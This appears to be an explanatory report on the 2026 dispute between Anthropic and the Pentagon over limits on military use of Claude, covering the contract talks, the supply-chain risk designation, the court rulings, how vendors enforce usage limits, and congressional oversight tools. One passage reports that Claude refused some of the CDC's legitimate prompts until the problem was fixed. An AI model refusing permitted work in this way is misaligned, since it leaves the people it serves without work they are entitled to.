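# The role of legislatures when executives and AI companies clash over military use

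## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what Congress can do

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (DOD) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over what the military may do with commercial AI. Anthropic supplied Claude to DOD on terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. DOD wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Neither side gave way on the two exceptions. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a security risk.

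A usage limit is a rule on what a customer may do with an AI model, set by a contract clause, company policy, technical block or statute. Anthropic refused to give up two such limits, which became known as its red lines. The company and a cabinet secretary were fighting over rules that Congress could have enacted or rejected by law. Legislatures have intervened in earlier conflicts between security agencies and private firms through hearings, mandatory reports, conditions on funding and statutes, with widely varying results. How much these tools could have helped in 2026 depends first on what happened and how quickly.

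### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 they had access to a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. DOD's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and then cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 DOD signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

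Anthropic's terms for military customers were already looser than its public ones, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The military terms included the two red lines from the start, and DOD still cleared the company and signed with it.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and DOD discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, DOD's internal portal for generative AI. DOD told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance,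 he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". This second argument was really a complaint about Congress, because a clause allowing every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does, and Anthropic thought the law had a gap.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to all AI vendors, instructing DOD in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The disagreement was also becoming public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and Hegseth said DOD would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

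Amodei and his head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, DOD would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts on security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require private firms to prioritize defense needs, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable, an inconsistency the judge later counted against the government.

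Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that DOD, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give DOD the access it wanted.

Trump answered the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. He posted on Truth Social that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it, such as DOD, six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing DOD to make the designation and that no firm doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

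### The designation and the lawsuits

Civilian agencies started cutting off Claude within hours, before any formal document existed. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated March 2. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3 and notified several congressional committees by letter, as the statute requires. His letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat.

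O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the February 27 announcements came on the eve of a war with Iran, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply DOD's classified systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

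Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because DOD had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges declined on April 8 to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and they upheld it on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

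### Where relations stood in December 2026

DOD had replaced Claude by the fall. By May 1 it had reportedly agreed to use models from eight other companies in classified systems, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Ten days later Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

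In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including Claude, which had been the model in Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence data (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre, 2026). A week later, the technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven, said that DOD had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). He and Michael both have reasons to describe the switch as painless. But DOD did make the switch in about seven months, partly in wartime. A vendor's refusal can cause DOD delay and trouble, but it does not stop DOD for long when several comparable models are for sale.

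Anthropic's break with the rest of the government was less complete. In April it announced Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, which is part of DOD, was starting to deploy Mythos. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company switched both off for everyone until the department lifted the order on June 30, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

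At the start of December 2026, DOD was using other companies' models, and Anthropic had a judgment in its favor under one statute and a ruling against it under another. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full appeals court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor. A win there would remove a label from Anthropic but would not restore the contract or the two limits, because even Judge Lin, who found the government's conduct illegal, wrote that DOD is free to choose its AI vendor.

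Congress made none of the decisions in this chronology, but the executive's threats and orders relied on powers that earlier Congresses had granted in the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the two designation statutes of 2010 and 2018. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control. Former defense and intelligence officials wrote to lawmakers to protest, and several senators introduced bills. In May, the Congressional Research Service said Congress could investigate DOD's authority to make the designation, legislate on sensitive uses of AI, or wait for the courts.

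### Who makes US defense law

Under Article I of the Constitution, Congress declares war, raises and supports armies, maintains a navy and makes rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". The executive can spend only public money that Congress has appropriated, and Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. Article II makes the president commander in chief. The usual reading is that Congress decides what forces exist, what they may buy and what general rules bind them, while the president directs them in the field. The line between a general rule and an order in the field is disputed. A ban on a type of weapon looks like a general rule. A requirement that an officer approve each strike is harder to classify, and presidents tend to say that it intrudes on command.

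The best-known guide to that argument is Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in the 1952 Supreme Court ruling that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. Where Congress has said nothing, the outcome is uncertain and tends to depend on events. Hegseth's January memorandum was close to this last case. Congress had passed no law on which usage limits DOD should accept from an AI vendor, so the secretary set the policy himself.

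Procurement follows the same division. Congress passes procurement statutes, DOD turns them into regulations, and contracting officers choose the vendors and sign the contracts. Nobody in Congress approves the terms of an ordinary software contract. Anthropic argued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the authority to order every agency to stop using its products. It was the only claim the company lost outright. The court held that Anthropic's passing references to procurement statutes and Congress's power of the purse did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his powers. The ruling rejected a thin argument and leaves room for a stronger one, particularly if Congress passes a statute directly on the point.

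Most defense legislation moves through two sets of committees. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees handle policy. Each year they write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which creates and ends programs, sets rules for DOD and recommends spending levels but provides no money. The money comes from appropriations acts, which the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write, usually with conditions on how DOD may spend it. Each chamber passes its own version of a bill, and the two then negotiate a common text in a conference, where provisions are often dropped. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since the early 1960s, while most stand-alone bills never become law, so members prefer to put their military proposals in the NDAA.

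Autonomous weapons fall under the Armed Services committees, but surveillance of Americans also concerns the Intelligence and Judiciary committees, which write most of the law on it. The sponsors of a single bill covering both of Anthropic's red lines would therefore have to satisfy more committee chairs.

Congress's yearly defense cycle runs from the president's budget request, usually early in the year, to an NDAA that Congress often finishes in December. Hegseth's memorandum came seven weeks before the break with Anthropic, and his ultimatum lasted three days. No ordinary bill could have settled the matter in that time. At that speed, Congress can only ask questions, threaten to withhold funding, or rely on laws it passed years before.

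### The levers, and three tests for them

Most oversight levers, the means by which a legislature changes what the executive does, are inquiries, reporting requirements, funding decisions or statutes. Members of Congress can hold hearings, demand documents, subpoena witnesses, or ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate. They can require a department to report every year or each time it uses a particular power. They can refuse funding, forbid its use for a named purpose, or withhold part of it until an official does what Congress asked. They can also pass statutes that prohibit conduct or narrow a power the executive already has, such as the power to designate suppliers. The Senate can stall nominees, which is quick but usually gets only a promise from an individual.

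These levers have a long record, and it is easy to read too much into it. A hearing that fills the newspapers may change nothing, and a dull reporting clause may matter ten years later. Three questions, put to every case, help to separate the two:

1. Effect: did the lever change executive conduct in that dispute?
2. Durability: did the change outlast the officials involved?
3. Verification: could anyone outside the executive check compliance?

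Effect is the hardest to establish, because departments drop policies for many reasons and rarely credit Congress. The order of events helps, since a committee deserves less credit if DOD was already retreating before the committee acted. By this standard, a law that Congress passes after a dispute ends has no effect on that dispute, even if it shapes the next one.

Hegseth set the "any lawful use" policy by memorandum, and a later secretary could reverse it the same way. A later secretary could also abandon any assurance that a predecessor gave a committee under questioning. Statutes last longer, but Congress writes expiry dates and waivers into many of them, and an annual funding condition lapses unless Congress renews it.

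Anthropic's own limits were hard to verify. The company could not see the prompts that DOD typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy, so it depended on DOD to keep its word. A statute would be stronger than the contract, but someone would still have to check that DOD complied. Inspectors general do this work inside departments and also report to Congress, but they are executive officials whom the president can remove. Congressional committees with access to classified material, the Government Accountability Office, and the courts, if a case reaches them, are outside the executive branch.

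Congress already had one small check in place when the Anthropic dispute began. When it gave DOD the power to exclude risky suppliers, it required the secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain the decision to congressional committees. Hegseth made the finding and sent the letters, but they did not describe any less intrusive measure that DOD had considered. The designation took effect at once anyway, so the requirement did not change what he did that week, though it remains in the statute and will bind his successors. DOD disclosed its determination and the memorandum behind it to Anthropic only after the company sued. A judge then reviewed the file and found no sign that DOD had weighed any alternative.

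## How company limits on military use work, and where they stop

The simplest way for a company to limit military use of its AI is to decline the work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a DOD program that used its software to analyze drone footage. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. DOD continued Maven with other contractors, and it became the Palantir system that later ran on Claude. Google dropped its ban in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 100 Google workers asked for limits similar to Anthropic's on military use of Gemini. In April the company signed a classified deal with DOD anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

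Anthropic tried something harder, selling to the military while ruling out two uses. Companies can set such limits in several ways, which differ mainly in who would notice a breach and what the company could then do.

### The forms a limit takes

A usage policy is a list of prohibited uses that customers accept along with the product. Anthropic's red lines took this form, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". The commercial version of Claude also has software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a weaker system, which scored prompts for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If DOD had crossed a red line, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak, a journalist or a contractor. The company could then have protested, sued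 or stopped selling.

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports instead that Claude Gov had filters that could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers working with DOD could monitor queries. The court record is better evidence. Anthropic had an interest in telling a judge that it had little control over Claude, because DOD was accusing it of being able to sabotage the model. But the government had strong reason to dispute Anthropic's claim and did not.

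A company can also write the limit into a contract it negotiates with DOD, so that DOD's lawyers have agreed to the wording. A breach is just as hard to see from outside, but a company that finds out can point to a promise. Small phrases can determine how much that promise covers. In the talks with Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, DOD offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let DOD decide that doing so was not appropriate.

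Refusals and filters do not depend on anyone discovering a breach. A company can train the model to decline certain requests, or run separate software, called a classifier, that checks requests and blocks some of them. A company that runs the filter itself also sees the attempt. But these tools screen requests by their content, and the same request can be proper from one official and abusive from another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The opposite error, allowing an abusive request, is harder to catch. For example, an analyst who asks for a summary of one person's movements may have a warrant, or may be working through a list of thousands.

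Whether a company can keep a filter running depends on where the model runs. Once Anthropic handed Claude Gov over to DOD or its main contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the model. It could change Claude only by training a replacement, which DOD and the cloud providers would test before accepting. OpenAI kept its models in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), this lets the company update its classifiers and check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI also declined to put models on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone, which could steer a weapon without a link to the cloud. That rules out some autonomous weapons, but it does not by itself stop a model in the cloud from picking targets for a weapon that has a link.

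Company staff with security clearances may see more than a filter detects. OpenAI's February 27 contract provides for company engineers to help military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). These engineers might well notice misuse, but secrecy law would stop them from telling the public, and their job is to help the military use the system. The company could raise the matter with DOD, withdraw its people or end the contract.

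### What the companies agreed with DOD

The Intercept's article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI share much of their wording. All four companies agreed to build prototypes, to refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and to brief DOD on the risks of future models. DOD could also brief the companies on its missions and plans.

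Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this closeness casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. That goes a little far, because "autonomous systems" could mean a drone that carries supplies, which a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would allow. But the phrase does show that Anthropic had signed up for work close to one of its own red lines.

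The released papers contain little about limits on military use. OpenAI's contract is the only one among them for classified networks, and the government redacted its entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified contracts, which may include one.

OpenAI published parts of its deal, which lets DOD use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DOD policy "requires human control". The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left open the use of location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data.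 It also said that DOD intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI said it did not expect the government to break the contract, but that "we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." Termination is the ordinary remedy, but it is a weak one here. OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach, then stand by its own reading of the law against that of DOD's lawyers. Termination would end OpenAI's involvement, but DOD could move the work to another vendor. The people under surveillance did not sign the contract and would ordinarily have no claim under it.

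OpenAI relies more on its filters, which it says it controls fully. But even by OpenAI's account, DOD wanted a model that would seldom refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that DOD removed it. DOD says no active contract contains the phrase. Neither had released the final text when the article appeared, and the government redacted the matching passage in the February 27 contract.

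Google gave up more in its Pentagon deal. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a report in The Information that the parties agree the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "will not", and as written, the sentence allows mass surveillance with appropriate oversight. Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google can still turn down particular projects. It pulled out of a DOD contest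 to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

Less is known about xAI than about the other companies. Fortune reported in May that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's, which allow use for "any lawful purpose".

### What "any lawful use" leaves open

If a contract permits every lawful use, the uses it permits change whenever the law does. OpenAI said its own deal was different because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so DOD would have to follow them even if the government later loosened them.

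In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld, who founded a legal technology company together, examined the published clauses and concluded that OpenAI was wrong. They note that investment treaties and contracts sometimes contain a "freezing clause", which states that only the law on the signing date applies. The published text has none. They also cite Supreme Court cases, including one from 1911 in which a couple lost the lifetime rail passes that a railroad had given them in a settlement, because Congress had since banned free passes.

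The cases support their argument less than the contract text does. The rail-pass case shows that a contract cannot protect conduct from a stricter law. OpenAI was concerned about a looser law, and in principle DOD could promise to keep to today's standard even after the law loosens. But the published clauses contain no clear promise to do so. The only dated rule in them is the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, DOD's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, and the sentence citing it mostly describes what the directive requires. The clause on human control refers to law and department policy without a date. As Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said in a remark quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, DOD "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

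DOD's own lawyers decide day to day what counts as lawful. In an exercise that Mowshowitz reprints, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, showed how much room they have by playing an "evil" DOD lawyer reading OpenAI's improved March wording. The contract bars "surveillance" and mentions the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States. Carson argued that "surveillance" in FISA means intercepting communications, so running purchased location records through an AI model is only data analysis. He also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest persistence, so a single query about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York is neither. Carson did not predict that DOD would argue this. He thought the clause was a real improvement if DOD applied it in good faith, since it goes beyond current law.

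### What the law already forbids

Some of what Anthropic refused to allow is illegal anyway. The table lists acts that fall within the red lines or close to them.

| Act | Does existing law forbid it? | Who can change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes without a court order | Generally yes, under FISA and the Fourth Amendment | Congress, within constitutional limits |
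| Demanding a week of a person's location records from a phone company without a warrant | Generally yes, under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on the Fourth Amendment | The Supreme Court |
| Using the armed forces for domestic policing | Yes, unless the Constitution or a statute authorizes it | Congress |
| Buying location or browsing data on millions of Americans and having AI profile them | No general ban | Executive agencies, which set their own rules for such data |
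| Fielding a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action | No statute forbids it, but Directive 3000.09 sets conditions | DOD |
| Using any weapon, autonomous or not, to attack civilians deliberately or indiscriminately | Yes, under the law of war | Governments, by treaty |

The main gap on surveillance is data that the government buys. A 1986 statute stops phone and internet companies from handing customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover brokers who collect similar information from apps and advertisers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it needed no warrant to buy such data. Amodei (2026) gave this gap as the basis for his surveillance limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that separate records of where a person went and what they read reveal little,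 but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". The expense of human analysts used to protect most people from this. According to Mowshowitz, who relies partly on private sources, the last talks with DOD also broke down over bulk analysis. He says that Anthropic offered to allow use under FISA, but DOD still insisted on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans.

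Under Directive 3000.09, DOD must design autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. It also requires testing and, for some weapons, a review by senior officials, which the deputy secretary can waive in cases of urgent military need. It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a weapon could pass every review in the directive and still cross Anthropic's red line. A contract that forbids autonomous weapons only where policy requires human control would permit such a weapon.

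### Who should set the limits

*Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published a week before the break, argues that Congress should decide the limits on military AI. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, starts from the principles that companies may choose their customers and terms, and that in a democracy the military must decide how it uses its tools. Nobody, he argues, would want Lockheed Martin to tell DOD which missions an F-35 may fly. The principles are compatible as long as a company that refuses loses only the business. But then its refusal cannot constrain the government, which "will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". He argues that only a statute would survive a change of supplier or president, and that Congress already regulates what the military buys.

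Rozenshtein tests the argument by imagining a normal administration in 2029. If xAI refused to let its models support civil rights enforcement, he argues, that president should be free to drop xAI. People who cheer Anthropic's limits would have to accept limits from companies whose values they dislike. They would also have to accept that Congress might permit some of what Anthropic forbids. Rozenshtein thinks reasonable people can disagree about both of Anthropic's red lines.

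He was mostly right, since DOD did find other suppliers. But "unconstrained" was an overstatement, because days after refusing Anthropic, DOD accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data. The public quarrel with Anthropic seems to have improved OpenAI's terms, at least on paper. The argument is also about where rules should ultimately come from. It doesn't address what should happen until Congress makes them, and until then a company's limits may be the only ones that go beyond existing law.

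DOD objected that a supplier must not enter the chain of command. In the March memorandum behind the supply-chain risk designation, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" and an "approval role in the operational decision chain". In court he traced this to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told DOD it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, DOD had a point about the exception, because no commander should have to phone a software company in the middle of an operation. But the red line itself requires no call, since DOD knows about it in advance and can plan around it or buy something else.

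Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later dropped that claim, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to DOD's concerns, and its 2–1 majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

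The OpenAI deal fits badly with DOD's objection. OpenAI runs its own filters in the cloud and can update them, which gives it far more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had with a written policy it could not enforce. DOD accepted OpenAI's arrangement on the day it broke with Anthropic. Perhaps DOD minded a supplier stating conditions in public more than one keeping technical control. It may also have trusted OpenAI to use that control sparingly.

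Anthropic replied that its exceptions covered broad areas of use and never particular operations. Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the exceptions on weapons and surveillance. He argued, mainly on technical grounds, that the models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and he had offered to work with DOD on improving them. A manufacturer is entitled to say what its product cannot safely do, although DOD also tests the models and could reach its own view. This reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, and Amodei acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense. His argument on surveillance was a judgment about what the law ought to forbid. He may well be right, but a company's chief executive has no special authority to make that judgment for the country.

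Broad categories also leave much of warfare unrestricted. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's red lines allow this as long as people decide whether to strike. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

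Mowshowitz defends company limits outright, writing that such restrictions are ordinary in defense contracts and that "all lawful use" was the unusual demand. He gives no examples, and a restriction on who may repair an aircraft is very different from one on whom the government may watch. His better argument is that contracts can protect people where the law does not. Anthropic wanted to exclude some domestic surveillance that DOD considers legal and that he thinks courts would allow, so the contract clause is the only protection against it. He also reports that both sides believed an "all lawful use" contract would make it illegal for a vendor to design safeguards that refuse lawful requests, though he does not vouch for that reading. In a related argument to the California court, thirty-eight employees of major AI companies said that the people who build these systems best understand how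 others could misuse them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, distrusts companies in the role of setting limits on military use. She told The Intercept that private corporations are making determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Her objection is stronger against a company that decides what the military may do, for example by running the filters on a system that troops depend on, than against one that only declines to supply something.

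Company limits are a weak backstop because they last only while companies want to keep them and can afford to. Google's ban on weapons work lasted less than seven years. OpenAI removed its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the contract. If the other leading developers had kept the same two limits, DOD would have had to accept them, do without the best models or ask Congress for help. But by May, according to Fortune, six other companies had agreed to "any lawful purpose" or something close to it.

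## Hearings, investigations and required reports

Congress can hardly write sensible limits without knowing how DOD uses AI, and much of that use takes place on classified networks. Asking for this information is also the quickest step Congress can take, since a letter takes an afternoon and a statute usually takes most of a year. But the majority party holds most of the power to compel answers, and in 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers.

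### Who can ask, and what happens if DOD refuses

| Lever | Who can start it | What the executive must produce | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing | Another letter, or publicity |
| Briefing | Any member can ask, but committees have the best chance | Whatever it chooses to tell, usually in private | The chair can call a hearing |
| Hearing | The chair of a committee or subcommittee | A witness, by custom | The committee can subpoena the witness |
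| Subpoena | A committee majority, or the chair where its rules allow | The documents or testimony it names | A contempt vote, then a prosecution or a lawsuit |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) review | A committee, including its senior minority member | Records, which GAO has a legal right to see | GAO reports the refusal and can sue |
| Inspector general review | Anyone can ask, but the inspector general decides | Records and interviews within the department | The inspector general tells Congress |
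| Report or notice required by law | Congress, by statute | What the statute lists, by its deadline | Nothing automatic, unless the law ties money to it |

In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, concluded that individual members of Congress have no oversight authority of their own, including ranking members, who lead the minority on each committee. The executive can answer their requests as a courtesy. A 1928 statute lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee demand information from agencies. It is unsettled whether they can enforce these demands in court, because a case on the question ended in 2023 before the Supreme Court could rule.

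A letter from the majority gets more attention but can also fail. In September and October 2025, Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its ranking Democrat, asked Hegseth for the orders and legal reasoning behind military strikes on suspected drug boats. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) noted that two earlier NDAAs already required DOD to share such orders. By October 31 DOD had not provided the documents, and the two senators published their letters, according to Roll Call's *SASC leaders press DOD for legal justification of boat strikes* (2025).

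Only a committee's chair can grant a request for a hearing. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) released a letter asking the Senate majority leader for public hearings on the Iran war. The senators who signed it could threaten only to pursue "other options" for a debate on the Senate floor.

Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to charge officials who withhold material on the president's instructions. Lawsuits to enforce subpoenas are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not hear from him until June 2021. A statute lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court, but it exempts most executive officials acting in their official capacity.

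Minority members can seek a review from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or an inspector general without the committee chair's support. GAO gives ranking members' requests the same priority as those of chairs, though a review can easily take a year. An inspector general can move faster and has staff inside the department. But the defense secretary can stop the DOD inspector general from examining certain sensitive matters, including operational plans and intelligence, though Congress must be told.

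### The Truman Committee

In early 1941 Congress had just appropriated more than $10 billion for defense, and Senator Harry Truman of Missouri suspected that the Defense Department's predecessors were spending it badly. According to *The Truman Committee*, a Senate history, he traveled 10,000 miles to tour military bases and found contractors earning a fixed profit no matter how inefficiently they worked. On March 1 the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee with Truman as chairman. Its remit, quoted in the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, covered the "procurement and construction" of everything from munitions to army camps.

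The committee started with seven senators and $15,000. More than half of that paid the salary of its chief counsel, Hugh Fulton, a young prosecutor. Before taking the job, Fulton asked whether the inquiry would be a "whitewash", according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Keeping Watch on the Home Front*. The budget grew to about $360,000 over Truman's three years as chairman.

Truman had read the reports of a Civil War committee that harassed generals over strategy, and he limited his own inquiry to contracts, production and waste. He asked the public for facts on the radio and received thousands of letters. Staff checked the leads, senators visited sites, and the committee then held hearings and published a report. Between 1941 and 1948 it held 432 public hearings and 300 closed ones and issued 51 reports. The first inquiry covered army camp construction. One camp in Pennsylvania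 cost more than ten times its original estimate. In response, the army changed how it awarded contracts, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*.

The committee's best-known contractor case concerned aircraft engines that Wright Aeronautical, a subsidiary of Curtiss-Wright, built in Lockland, Ohio, under heavy pressure to raise output. After complaints from the plant, the committee's investigators took testimony in closed session. An Army Air Forces inspector testified that when he objected to rough bearings, he "was told that during war time we couldn't be too choosey". An army official described three engines on the loading dock, ready to ship, that proved unfit for any airplane when workers took them apart. Employees said managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork identifying bad parts so that the parts could go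 out as good ones.

The committee published its findings in July 1943. The company denied them, and the War Department at first defended the engines. Some army officials treated writing to elected officials about such problems as "insubordination". But the army dismissed a civilian adviser for irregular inspections, and in 1944 a court-martial convicted three officers of neglect of duty. The committee could not punish anyone itself, but making the evidence public made it hard for the army to do nothing. Defense Media Network's *Senator Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee* describes another case, in which the Justice Department charged Anaconda Wire and Cable in December 1942 with supplying defective combat wire.

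Popular accounts credit the committee with saving $10 billion to $15 billion. The U.S. Senate Historical Office says "billions" but offers no calculation, and a good one seems hard to make because it would require knowing what the war would have cost without the committee. The changes to army contracting and the engine case are better evidence of its effect. Historians are more reserved about whether it achieved its larger aims. Truman wanted small firms to get more of the work, but his biographer Alonzo Hamby concluded that this "was never feasible" and that the war made big manufacturers bigger. Critics at the time also accused the committee of avoiding the issue of racial discrimination by contractors.

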